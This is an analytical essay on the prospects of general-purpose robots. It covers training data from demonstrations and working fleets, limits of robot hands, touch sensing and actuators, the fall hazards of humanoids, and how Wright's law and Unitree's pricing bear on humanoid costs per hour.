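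In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting customers adapt its latest models to their own robots. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how customers record demonstrations, train the model, test it, and use its failures to decide what to record next. Almond, a robot maker, spent four days on this cycle before its robot could smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly. Other customers use the models for cooking, packing and driving a wheel loader. These examples show how widely the models can be adapted but don't measure their reliability.

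Google DeepMind released its latest robotics model in November 2026, and Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced it as the company's most capable yet. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports DeepMind's results on more than 200 tasks. Success rates rose by between 30 per cent and 100 per cent (a doubling), depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 per cent faster. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists gains on single tasks, including closing a toolbox (from 0 to 93 per cent), taking down a hanging cup (from 29 to 75 per cent) and sweeping rubbish into a dustpan (from 0 to 52 per cent).

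The previous version, from July, was uneven in these abilities. A humanoid with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but in only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in and 40 per cent of attempts to close a ziplock bag (Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*). A smaller model in the same family could adapt to a new two-armed robot, usually with fewer than 200 examples (Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026).

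DeepMind also tested the November model on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz factories. Humanoids took metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed, succeeding 96 per cent of the time. Kanishka Rao, a DeepMind director, expects the remaining 4 per cent to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Reaching 99.9 per cent would mean cutting failures by a factor of 40, which would take 1,600 times as much data if failures followed a power law with α at 0.5. A company might need less data if it trained the robot only for that job, but Parada told reporters that developers must choose between maximum accuracy in specific situations and a broad range of abilities.

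The companies reported all these results, on tasks they chose, so the results can't be combined into a single curve of progress. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* advises taking such demonstrations with "a large grain of salt" and says robot AI is still very limited, though that could conceivably change very quickly. The results do show that models now need little robot data to learn a new task. If a task takes one hour of robot data, 10,000 tasks would take 10,000 hours, about what Generalist was collecting every week in 2025. Models now need most of their data for the general training beforehand, which can use recordings of people.

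### Data from robots at work

Goldberg proposes to close the data gap by putting robots to work before they are general-purpose. Engineers would combine learned models with conventional methods, such as programs that calculate a collision-free path from geometry. They can test and repair each part separately, which makes it easier to build a robot reliable enough to sell. The robots would record data as they worked, and engineers would use it to improve them and teach them related tasks.

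Besides Waymo's driverless taxis, his main example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines sort packages. In four years they sorted over 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package. The company then used this data to help develop machines that stack packages. Each sorting machine still drops a package a few times an hour, which at that rate is roughly one in every 100 to 200, but customers accept this because a person can easily step in. A robot that handled glassware or looked after patients would have to be much more reliable before anyone could use it to collect data.

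General-purpose robots have to be useful before customers will buy enough of them to collect much data. Physical Intelligence, for example, had no revenue by late October 2026, when it was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Until such companies have sales, investors have to pay for data collection.

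Robots at work may also record data with too little variety. The world's 5 million industrial robots could record 100,000 years of movement in about a week if they ran day and night. But Goldberg notes that companies save little of this data, partly because welding and spot-painting hardly vary. The 2024 study's results also suggest that a model would learn far more from a thousand robots in a thousand different workplaces than from a thousand robots in one warehouse.

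Even with varied data, this loop produces exponential progress only if the number of robots grows fast enough. With α at 0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data. For the next halving to take no longer than the last, robots must collect data four times as fast, so each halving must lead to roughly four times as many robots in use. With α at 0.3, it must lead to roughly ten times as many. If the fleet grows by less, the robots keep improving, but each halving takes longer than the one before.

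Sales could rise that steeply for a while once robots became reliable enough to work without constant supervision. But if a fleet of 50,000 robots grew tenfold each time the error halved, it would reach 5 billion after five halvings, and the error would have fallen only 32-fold. To keep reducing the error at the same pace, developers would need better training methods or other sources of data.

General models weaken the objection that robots must be useful before they can collect much training data, because a company can now teach a robot a simple task in hours or days and put it to work sooner. Language models might not even need robot data to get started, since GPT-6 Astra could already steer a robot through simple tasks live, though slowly. Data from working robots would then matter most for making them reliable. A fleet that handles 100 million packages will encounter a one-in-a-million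 problem about 100 times, but the problem would almost certainly not occur in GEN-1's longest published run, in which it packed blocks 1,800 times in a row.

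## Hands, touch and motors

Training data can't give a robot a sensor it lacks or make its fingers stronger. Some roboticists think hands, skins and motors now hold robots back more than intelligence does. If so, even very capable AI would soon have to wait for engineers to build and test new parts. In their debate, Cotra leans towards blaming "bad brains" rather than "bad bodies" for how little useful work humanoids do, but Lee thinks the bodies also have a long way to go, because robot hands are clumsier than human ones and the machines wear out quickly and are hard to repair.

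### Brooks's argument about touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks uses two videos to illustrate how much people rely on touch. Both come from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies human touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons also measure stretch and force.

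Most training data for humanoids contains no information about touch. In 2025, Figure and Tesla both planned to train their robots on videos of people at work. Teleoperation records little more, according to Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks. Operators feel no forces at the robot's wrists, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and can only place things to within 1 to 3 centimetres. That is precise enough for folding a towel, but much too coarse for taking a match out of a box.

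According to Brooks, companies expect video to be enough to teach robots dexterity because neural networks learned to recognise speech and images and to write text from huge numbers of examples. He replies that people had chosen the inputs well in each of those cases. Speech software first splits sound into frequency bands, using methods that engineers developed to keep compressed telephone calls intelligible. Many image networks copy structures that biologists found in the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to preserve language. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch, so engineers don't yet know which signals a network needs.

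Brooks also doubts that robots should learn policies that only react to the current sensor readings. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so a robot may have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. He concludes that today's humanoids won't become dexterous, but says later machines with better sensors and training might.

The match experiment supports only part of this conclusion. Numb fingertips made the woman slow and clumsy, but she still lit the match. A robot that needed 28 seconds instead of seven could still be useful if it worked day and night. When a reader raised this point, Brooks answered that he wasn't arguing about speed and that robots trained this way won't learn the tasks at all. But the experiment may understate the importance of touch, because the woman could still feel the rest of her hand and had practised for years with normal fingertips.

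Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. A person without touch can't, for example, find the right object in the inside pocket of a bag. A third reader pointed out that language models mastered language without experience of the things that words refer to, which sceptics had thought impossible, so data that seems wrong for a task can sometimes be enough.

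ROBOTERA (2026), a Chinese company that makes robot hands, has since reported that a two-armed robot with five-fingered hands struck a match, lit a lamp and put the match in water with a 75 per cent success rate. The robot used Nvidia's GR00T 2 model. People had demonstrated the task while wearing an exoskeleton that recorded their hand movements and the force at their fingertips. The company's list of steps starts with striking the match, so the robot may not have had to pick one up, which was the hardest part for the woman with numb fingertips. The result still suggests that this kind of dexterity is closer than Brooks expected, and it fits his view that training data should include force.

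Other developers have started to record touch too. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attached a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels the forces on their joints, while sensors record what the robot touches. Changingtek Robotics (2026) sells a portable device that records images, hand position, force and touch, with 2.34 touch-sensing points per square centimetre. A human fingertip's 1,000 receptors are roughly a hundred times as dense, assuming the fingertip has an area of about 4 square centimetres.

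### How robot hands compare with human hands

The table compares human hands with several robot hands and sensors. The sensor counts and lifting weights come from Inference Magazine, and the figures for spatial detail come from Communications of the ACM. The reaction times come from Read (2024), in *Robotic Dexterity*. Jenny Read directs a robotics programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research.

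| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Touch sensors in one hand | About 17,000 | 17 in one model, 94 in another |
| Weight that one hand can lift | About 20 kg for an average man | 9 kg (NASA's Robonaut 2), 4 kg (Shadow Dexterous Hand) |
| Spatial detail at the fingertip | Can tell two points apart at about 3 mm | 0.03 to 0.1 mm with a camera-based fingertip |
| Reaction time | 25 milliseconds for some reflexes | About 1 millisecond |
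| Working life | Decades, with self-repair | Too short for industrial use in hands with jointed fingers, according to Brooks |

Robots have a better sense of touch than their sensor counts suggest. In a camera-based fingertip, a small camera sits behind a soft surface and films how objects press into it. One such camera can map the shape of a contact in very fine detail. People can't separate two points closer than about 3 millimetres, but they can distinguish textures that differ by only nanometres, so the robot's sense of touch isn't better in every respect. Robots also can't yet make good use of the detail they record, so part of the touch problem is interpreting that detail, which better AI could help with.

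Building a hand that is strong, small and durable is harder. In ARIA's *Robot hands with human capabilities* (2026), Udayan Bulchandani, whose company Arthur Robotics has ARIA funding, describes earlier attempts as bulky and still very far from human ability. Factories mostly use grippers with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. The German company Schunk sells over 1,000 varieties. Lee says a robot can't pay for itself if its elbow motor wears out after a week.

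Hands are attracting much more attention in 2026. Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026) reports that over 200 companies working on AI for robots attended Shanghai's World AI Conference in July, up from just over 80 a year earlier. The organisers listed dexterous hands as a major product category for the first time. Figure has added touch sensors and palm cameras to its humanoid's hands. ROBOTERA's newest hand can move in 16 independent ways, though the company is releasing only 40 at first.

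The Shadow Hand has also gained a better sense of touch. ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026) describes TACTO, an electronic skin from the company Touchlab that covers the fingertips and measures how force spreads across them. In one experiment, an AI model used the skin's signals to help a robot hand hold melting ice without dropping it. The skin kept working throughout a robotics conference in June, where different people used it repeatedly. That is a better test than a single laboratory demonstration, but it is very short compared with years of factory work.

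### Falling robots

Brooks's second argument is that a humanoid's legs can injure people nearby when it loses its balance. Human legs are springy, and their tendons store energy from one step to use in the next. Today's humanoids mostly have stiff legs and stay upright with powerful motors, which put a lot of energy into the legs whenever the robot starts to tip. That energy goes into the ground if the robot recovers its balance, but if it doesn't, a metal leg may swing through the air and hit someone very hard.

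The danger rises steeply with size. Suppose engineers multiply every length of a robot by s and use the same materials. Its volume and mass rise by s³, so at the same speed its limbs carry s³ times as much energy. Brooks uses this calculation to warn that a robot twice as tall needs eight times the energy. A simple fall is even worse, because the robot's centre of mass also drops s times as far:

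energy of a fall = mass × gravity × height, which grows as s³ × s = s⁴

| Height compared with the small robot | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1 | 3.4 | 8 |
| Energy of a fall | 1 | 5.1 | 16 |
| Cross-section of a leg | 1 | 2.25 | 4 |

As a robot gets bigger, its mass grows faster than the cross-section of its legs, which determines their strength. Larger robots therefore need proportionally thicker legs, which add more mass. Standing safely beside a half-sized humanoid is little evidence that a full-sized one is safe. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-sized robot when it walks. He doesn't expect regulators to approve such robots for shared spaces until someone designs a safer kind.

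One commenter, apparently from Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid Digit, replied that humanoids can work in separate areas, as many industrial robots do. The commenter called a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave such an area "conservative". Brooks, who had once stood much too close to a Digit when it fell, was unconvinced.

Better AI can make robots fall less often. Quanta Magazine (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the fluid walk of the newest Atlas, whose 2015 predecessor walked slowly and haltingly. But software can't make a robot lighter or keep it upright when its power fails. If a robot became twice as tall and better control prevented nine out of ten falls, its falls would still release 60 per cent more energy in total. Engineers can avoid much of the problem by using wheels, which Brooks expects many future humanoids to have. His safety argument therefore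 casts doubt on whether robots will soon walk among people, but not on whether they will do useful work on flat floors.

### What hardware research involves

ARIA's robotics programme illustrates what better hardware would require. It began with £57 million for 26 projects, according to the University of Cambridge's *Three Cambridge robotics projects part of £57m ARIA programme*. ARIA's *Robot Dexterity* now puts the budget at £94 million. Read wants the programme to transform robotic manipulation within five years.

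She divides the work into seven stages, from defining the task to testing the finished hand. A team can design a hand and check the design in simulation entirely on a computer, but the team needs workshops and laboratories to build and test the components and the complete hand.

Several projects are developing electronic skins. Touchlab's founder, Zaki Hussein, says a rigid touch sensor can distort the force it measures, so the skin has to be soft as well as durable. One Cambridge team is building tiny sensors that measure temperature and force in three dimensions. Another uses electrical impedance tomography, in which electrodes pass small currents through a conductive material and a computer uses the electrical changes to locate where something is pressing on it. That team wants robots to use scissors, screwdrivers and chopsticks.

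Other projects replace electric motors with artificial muscles. Artimus Robotics makes soft pouches of liquid with electrodes on them. When the voltage rises, the electrodes attract each other and squeeze the liquid, which changes the shape of the pouch and moves the joint. The pouches use almost no energy to hold a position. In ARIA's *Smarter Robot Bodies, one year on*, Nick Kellaris of Artimus reports that the muscles now produce ten times as much force for their weight as they did at the start of the project. This suggests that human engineers can make rapid progress on new hardware, at least on one measure and from an early stage. The muscles still need better materials and faster manufacturing.

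A third group of projects tries to remove the gearbox, which adds cost, weight and inertia, as techUK's *Robot Actuators* (2025) explains. A gearbox with a ratio of N multiplies the motor's torque by N. But the motor also has to speed up N times as fast as the joint, and the gearbox multiplies its resistance by N again:

inertia felt at the joint = N² × inertia of the motor

With a gear ratio of 100, the joint behaves as if the spinning part of the motor had 10,000 times its real inertia. The arm is then hard to stop, and a light touch at the fingertip hardly moves the motor, so the robot can't use the motor to sense the contact. The company Wavedrives uses magnets that transmit force without touching. Another company, Sangtera, is developing an actuator driven by surface tension that would be small enough to fit inside a finger joint, where ordinary motors become inefficient.

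AI could do part of the work on all three kinds of hardware.

| Hardware | Work AI could do on a computer | Work that needs fabrication and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic skin | Decide where to put sensors and wires; learn to recognise slipping | Make the material; check that its readings stay accurate after long use |
| Artificial muscle | Model how a finger bends; write its controller; suggest new materials | Make the materials; measure force and speed; find out when the muscle fails |
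| Gearless drive | Calculate magnetic fields; compare many arrangements of magnets | Make small, precise parts; measure heat, efficiency and wear |

Simulation probably helps most with magnets, because physicists can calculate magnetic fields accurately. It helps less with the wear of a new soft material, because engineers must first measure how the material behaves.

AI is well suited to reducing some of the current delays. Researchers at the University of Bristol built a computer model of a finger with artificial muscles to study how it bends and grips before anyone built the finger itself. In ARIA's *New material systems for HASEL actuators* (2025), Efi Psomopoulou says that turning the design into a working simulation took longer than expected, and that automating this step would let the team compare many designs quickly. Vsim, a company in the same ARIA programme, says its simulator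 has cut the time needed to train a robot on a task from hours to minutes.

AI could also find designs that people wouldn't think of. Science News' *Move over, humanoids. Robotic body parts step up* describes how researchers in Lausanne and at MIT used machine learning to generate and analyse virtual hands. The resulting hand can crawl on its fingertips and hold objects in ways that a human hand can't. But one of the Cambridge teams is testing changes to the hardware and the policy together on real machines, rather than relying only on simulation.

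### Robots that AI could pilot now

People can already do some work by remotely controlling robots, and that work does not require any of this new hardware. The commenter on Inference Magazine's essay therefore expects a truly capable AI to steer existing robots at least as well as people do. The commenter recalls a video, probably at least ten years old, of a teleoperated robot folding sheets and clearing a table in a messy house.

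Read anticipated this argument. She accepts that a person can often do a task with a poor robot, but warns that this doesn't make the hardware suitable. The human brain is very good at working around bad hardware, and a computer may need a lot of expensive processing to do the same. This is mainly an objection about cost, though. An AI as adaptable as a person could still do the task with the poor hardware.

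The AI would also have to react quickly. GPT-6 Astra's slow live control in the SEAR experiments was fast enough to move a banana into a bowl, but not to catch a slipping glass.

In 2025 Holson proposed a useful test of what existing hardware can do. General Robots' *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* sets out 15 household tasks, which he chose because he thought current methods couldn't solve them. For example, spreading peanut butter seemed to need force feedback, and using a key seemed to need a hand with many fingers. Brooks cited the tasks as examples of everyday human dexterity.

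Holson expected robots to need years, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robots used only cameras and simple pincers. They turned a sock inside out, used a key, washed a greasy pan and made a peanut butter sandwich. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes Holson's response: "I was wrong on all those counts."

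Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52 per cent across the robots' tasks. Most tasks needed under nine hours of new data. A model without the company's general robot training failed at every task, so the improvement came from better software. The company says it could have done more to make the robots reliable. It didn't report how often a person steering the same robots would succeed. If an expert operator succeeded almost every time, most of the failures would be due to the AI, but if the operator also failed half the time, the pincers or the lack of touch would be a more likely cause.

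Two of the hardest tasks were physically impossible for the company's robot. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool. The table compares these with other tasks.

| Task | What existing robots can do |
|---|---|
| Folding towels and T-shirts | People can do it by teleoperation, and trained policies can too |
| Suturing in surgery | Surgeons can do it through specialised teleoperated robots |
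| Using a key | Possible with pincers and cameras, but not yet reliable |
| Peeling an orange | Possible with pincers if the robot also has a tool |
| Turning a shirt sleeve the right way out | Impossible with a gripper that is too wide |
| Finding a key in a pocket by feel | Needs touch, because cameras can't see inside |

A human operator may fail at a task even when the robot's hardware is adequate, because working at a distance makes any task harder. An AI could use all the robot's sensors directly, so it might eventually do better than any person with the same machine. It still couldn't do tasks that the hardware makes physically impossible, such as fitting a wide gripper into a narrow sleeve.

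### Useful work and every human task

Robots can do a lot of work without human-like hands, especially when people change the work to suit them. Warehouses now use many robots with suction cups, and makers of soft packaging have adapted their materials to make parcels easier for these robots to pick up. A pincer with a metal tool can peel an orange, even though a pincer alone can't. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and keep people for the rest. Those people would often have to be nearby, for example at a remote mine, so the last few per cent could still require many workers.

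Read expects better manipulation to add the most robots in warehouses and recycling, where the surroundings are fairly predictable. She expects the smallest increases in homes and personal care, in garment-making, where it is hard for robots to compete with cheap labour, and in factories that already use many robots. She says it is exceptionally challenging for robots even to help human carers, let alone replace them.

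Hardware limits are therefore a much stronger reason to think robots can't do every human task than to think they can't do much useful work. Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If someone could, the remaining problem would be cost. If nobody could at any price, researchers would first have to invent better muscles or skins.

An AI skilled at controlling robots could suddenly enable existing machines to do many new tasks, and the same software could run on every suitable robot. Once robots had learned nearly everything their bodies allowed, further progress would depend on new hands and sensors.

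## Whether robots will become cheap

A robot with good hands and good software still has to cost less than the worker it would replace. Some people expect robots to work for pennies an hour, because computing became cheaper by a steady percentage for decades and they think robots will too. Brooks rejects that comparison. Others expect very cheap robots because factories usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it.

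### Why a robot can't shrink like a circuit

Brooks argued in 2025 that computing became cheap because circuits could shrink. A digital circuit only has to detect whether a current is flowing. Early silicon circuits used far more current than this requires, so engineers could halve it about 22 times, a factor of 4 million, and the circuits still worked.

Better design doesn't reduce the weight a robot arm has to lift, which limits how small the arm can be. Brooks guesses that today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be for the loads that people handle, so prices might eventually fall to a quarter of today's level, which would bring a $100,000 humanoid down to $25,000.

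The computers inside a robot can still get cheaper as chips do, but they are a small part of its cost. According to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, computing and control make up 10 to 15 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, so making these free would lower that cost by 15 per cent at most. Actuators, the units that move the joints, make up 40 to 60 per cent.

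Brooks's argument is convincing about how much material a robot needs, but less so about its price. An 80-kilogram humanoid priced at $100,000 costs $1,250 per kilogram, while a 1,500-kilogram car that costs about $10,000 to make costs about $7 per kilogram. Most of the humanoid's price therefore comes from precise parts, small production runs, labour and profit, and these costs could fall without the robot becoming lighter. Humanoids need more precise parts than cars, so they probably won't get down to $7 per kilogram, but their price could fall by much more than a factor of four.

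### Wright's law

Wright's law is the best-known rule for how costs fall with production. It takes its name from Theodore Wright, an engineer who described the pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage, the cost learning rate:

C = C₀ · (X/X₀)^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − learning rate)

X is cumulative production, C is the cost of one unit, and X₀ and C₀ are their starting values. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, b is about 0.32.

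In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd estimates how much cheaper a $100,000 humanoid could become as production grows. He assumes that its cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, which is about the rate for solar power. Estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40 per cent. At 20 per cent, ten doublings would bring the cost down to about $10,700. He adds that a humanoid needs only about a tenth of the materials in a car, so it might eventually cost $1,000, or $2,000 if the parts for fine movement remain hard to make.

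The result depends heavily on the learning rate.

| Learning rate | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 5% | $59,900 |
| 10% | $34,900 |
| 20% | $10,700 |
| 30% | $2,800 |
| 40% | $600 |

Brooks's figure of $25,000 corresponds to a learning rate of about 13 per cent over ten doublings of total output, which is well within the range for other industries. At Todd's rate of 20 per cent, the cost would fall fourfold after just over six doublings. If annual humanoid output had quadrupled every year until it reached Denain and Rivière's figure of 16,000 in 2025, manufacturers would have made about 21,000 robots in total by the end of that year. Just over six doublings would raise that total to about 1.6 million, and ten would raise it to about 22 million. Brooks and Todd could therefore both be right about the first 1.5 million robots.

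### How long ten doublings take

Wright's law concerns cumulative production, but Todd reasons from yearly output. His shortcut works if output has been growing exponentially for a while, because the two then grow at the same rate. It fails if output jumps or levels off. For example, suppose manufacturers have made 20,000 robots in total and suddenly increase output from 10,000 to 10 million a year. Yearly output immediately rises a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, but cumulative production takes about two years to rise as much, to about 20 million robots.

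If cumulative production doubles every d years and the learning rate is 20 per cent, a robot that initially costs C₀ will cost C₀ · 0.8^(t/d) after t years. This decline is exponential, and it is faster when d is smaller.

| Cumulative production doubles every | Time for ten doublings | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 36% |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20% |
| 3 years | 30 years | 7% |

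Prices of industrial arms would probably fall even more slowly. About 5 million industrial robots are in use, and Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 arms in 2025. Output is growing slowly, so cumulative production probably takes seven or eight years to double. With a 20 per cent learning rate, arms would become only about 3 per cent cheaper each year.

If yearly output stops growing, cumulative production rises linearly. After a long time, the cost is proportional to t^(−0.32), so each further reduction takes longer. Suppose a company has made as many robots in the past as it now makes in one year. It needs one year to double its cumulative production, two more years to double it again and four more for the third doubling. The fifth doubling is complete after 31 years, when a robot costs a third as much as it did at the start, and the tenth after 1,023 years.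 Costs can therefore fall exponentially only while robot production grows exponentially.

### Objections to the learning curve

Many of a humanoid's parts come from much larger industries, so its cost doesn't follow a single learning curve. Denain and Rivière calculate that a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 per cent of the cameras that factories now make. Building more humanoids would hardly affect the cumulative production of cameras, so it wouldn't make cameras much cheaper. Suppose half of a $100,000 robot's cost falls by 20 per cent each time cumulative production of the robot doubles, and the other half stays the same. After ten doublings the robot costs about $55,000, compared with $10,700 if the whole cost fell at that rate.

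Costs can also fall when few robots are made, because other industries improve the parts. In January 2024 Goldman Sachs (2024) reported that the cost of a humanoid's parts had fallen by 40 per cent, when its analysts had expected costs to fall by 15 to 20 per cent a year. It put the manufacturing cost at $30,000 to $150,000, down from $50,000 to $250,000 a year earlier, and cited cheaper components, more suppliers and better designs. Very few companies were selling humanoids at the time, so experience in building them can't explain much of the fall.

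More production makes a product cheaper, but a lower price also attracts more buyers, which raises production. A past learning rate may reflect both effects. If a government or investor paid for a thousandfold increase in output that customers hadn't asked for, the cost might fall less than that rate implies.

### What robots have cost so far

Four-legged robots provide the best evidence that prices can fall more than fourfold. Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, China, has made them since 2017 and now also makes humanoids. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the prices of Unitree's smaller models.

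| Model | Year | Starting price |
|---|---|---|
| Laikago | 2018 | $45,000 |
| A1 | 2020 | $15,000 |
| Go1 | 2021 | $2,700, or up to $8,500 for the education version |
| Go2 | On sale in 2026 | $1,600 to $2,800, depending on version and region |

The entry price fell by a factor of 16 to 28. But the cheapest versions are basic consumer machines, while Laikago was mainly for laboratories. The price fell by a factor of about five from Laikago to the education version of the Go1. Denain and Rivière's often-quoted figure of over 90 per cent comes from comparing Chinese machines with those of Boston Dynamics, so it partly reflects differences between the machines.

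Humanoid prices have a much shorter history. Unitree's first humanoid, the H1, cost about $90,000. In the 12 to 18 months before June 2026, the price of the smaller G1 fell from over $50,000 to $27,300 before tax. Knuhtsen and colleagues have heard of deals well under $20,000. But one leading developer told Edwards its humanoid costs several hundred thousand dollars.

Two estimates of what a humanoid's parts cost differ almost as much as Brooks's present and eventual prices. Knuhtsen and colleagues examined the design of a G1, talked to manufacturers of every component, and estimated that its parts cost $8,976. Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Could Cost Just $13,000 by 2035* reports a Bank of America estimate of about $35,000 for a typical humanoid with mostly Chinese parts at the end of 2025. The G1 is smaller than many humanoids, which may explain much of the difference.

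Market forecasters mostly expect a fall in robot prices that is consistent with Brooks's argument. The IDTechEx forecast comes from EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*.

| Forecast | Start | Later | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDTechEx, average selling price | $114,700 in 2024 | $37,000 by 2030 | 3.1 |
| Bank of America, parts cost | $35,000 at the end of 2025 | $13,000 to $17,000 by 2030–2035 | 2.1 to 2.7 |
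| Brooks, price | – | Eventually | 4 |
| Todd, cost | $100,000 | After ten doublings | 9.3 |

If manufacturers completed ten doublings by 2035, Bank of America's forecast would imply a learning rate of only 7 to 9 per cent. Its analysts must therefore expect either production to grow much more slowly than Todd considers possible or costs to fall much less with each doubling.

Low Chinese prices may not be available everywhere. According to DealStreetAsia's *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO*, Unitree says its current robots have American approval, but the United States could bar future models. Knuhtsen and colleagues say Chinese components can be 20 to 40 per cent cheaper than Western ones. If that difference applied to every part of a G1, a Western company would pay roughly $11,000 to $15,000 for the same parts.

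### Lower costs, lower profits and smaller robots

A robot's price can fall without the robot becoming cheaper to make, because the company can accept a lower profit or sell a simpler machine. Unitree's *招股说明书* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, helps separate these causes. The table shows gross margins, the share of revenue left after production costs.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
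|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robots | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| Humanoids | 88% | 69% | 63% |

Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that the production costs of Unitree's four-legged robots fell by nearly half between 2022 and the first nine months of 2025, while the margin on them rose from 42 to 55 per cent. The average price therefore fell by only about 30 per cent, and Unitree kept part of the saving as profit. The company attributes the higher margin to better production methods, lower purchasing costs and a larger share of industrial models.

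These figures also give a rough estimate of the learning rate. Unitree sold about 2,400 four-legged robots in 2022 and over 30,000 from the start of that year to September 2025, so the running total doubled between three and four times. If costs fell by 46 per cent over that time, the learning rate was about 15 per cent. Counting robots sold before 2022 would mean fewer doublings and a higher rate, perhaps close to Todd's 20 per cent. The estimate is uncertain because the mix of models also changed.

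The humanoid figures are harder to interpret. Unitree sold only five humanoids in 2023, at prices it considers unrepresentative. In 2025 it cut prices, and sales shifted to the smaller G1, which has a lower margin. Even if production costs had stayed the same, the drop in margin from 69 to 63 per cent would have lowered the average price by about a sixth. The average price actually fell by over a third between 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, so the rest came from cheaper production and smaller robots.

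Competition could push prices down further without any technical progress. Unitree's overall margin in 2025 was 60 per cent, while the four rivals in its prospectus averaged 44 per cent. At a 44 per cent margin, a G1 with $8,976 of parts would sell for about $16,000, ignoring the cost of assembly. But prices could not keep falling this way for long, because a company has only so much margin to cut. Unitree also needs the money for research, which took 8.5 per cent of its revenue in 2025. Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026) reports that Unitree's net income fell by 53 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 as growth slowed.

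Automating robot factories might save little money. Unitree's workers still assemble most of its robots by hand, and the company's machinery was worth only 11 million yuan ($1.6 million) at the end of 2025, but direct labour was only 8 per cent of its production costs in the first nine months of that year. Materials were 80 per cent, so large savings would have to come from the companies that make the parts, or from designs that need fewer or simpler parts.

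### Cheap joints that overheat

The Unitree G1's joints have a simpler design that can lower costs but may have drawbacks for the buyer. Many humanoids use a small motor with a high-ratio gearbox, often a strain-wave gear, which is compact but hard to manufacture. The G1 uses a larger motor with a simple, low-ratio gearbox. Knuhtsen and colleagues say this design can be up to 80 per cent cheaper.

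The motor then has to produce more of the torque itself, which requires more current. Its heat output is:

P = I² · R

The heat produced in a motor's windings rises with the square of the current. Torque is roughly proportional to current, so twice the load produces about four times the heat. Early Unitree G1 humanoids could hold 2 or 3 kilograms with bent arms for only two or three minutes, and then typically needed about half an hour to cool down. Today's G1s can carry 5 kilograms for 10 to 15 minutes. This supports Brooks's point that a real load limits how far engineers can shrink a motor.

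The newer robots cost roughly half as much, and they also carry about twice the weight for about five times as long. This makes the G1 about 20 times cheaper per kilogram carried for a minute. But its performance started from a very low level, and it still overheats on hard jobs.

### From the price of a robot to the cost of an hour

The hardware cost of an hour's work is the robot's price divided by the number of hours it works before it wears out. A $25,000 robot that works day and night for three years works 26,280 hours, so its hardware costs about $0.95 an hour. If it works 2,000 hours a year over the same three years, like a full-time worker, the cost is about $4.20 an hour. Brooks is right that a fourfold price cut wouldn't bring the cost down to pennies, but the robot's work would still be very cheap by the standards of rich countries.

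The day-and-night figure assumes the robot is very durable. If it wore out after 5,000 hours, the hardware would cost $5 an hour however quickly the owner used those hours. Doubling the number of hours a robot lasts reduces its hardware cost per hour as much as halving its price.

Running a robot also costs money. Todd allows a third of the robot's price per year for maintenance, and 3 cents an hour for electricity at 300 watts. He estimates that the AI could initially cost $10 an hour, based on the price of OpenAI's o1 model, but expects this to fall by two-thirds each year, to about $1.10 after two years and about 1 cent after six. Edwards thinks one person could supervise 50 or more robots and step in only when something unusual happens.

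The next table applies these figures to a $25,000 robot that lasts three years. The other assumptions are a supervisor who costs $30 an hour and $12,000 for integration, which means fitting the robot into the workplace and connecting it to other machines.

| Cost per hour | Day and night | 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $0.95 | $4.17 |
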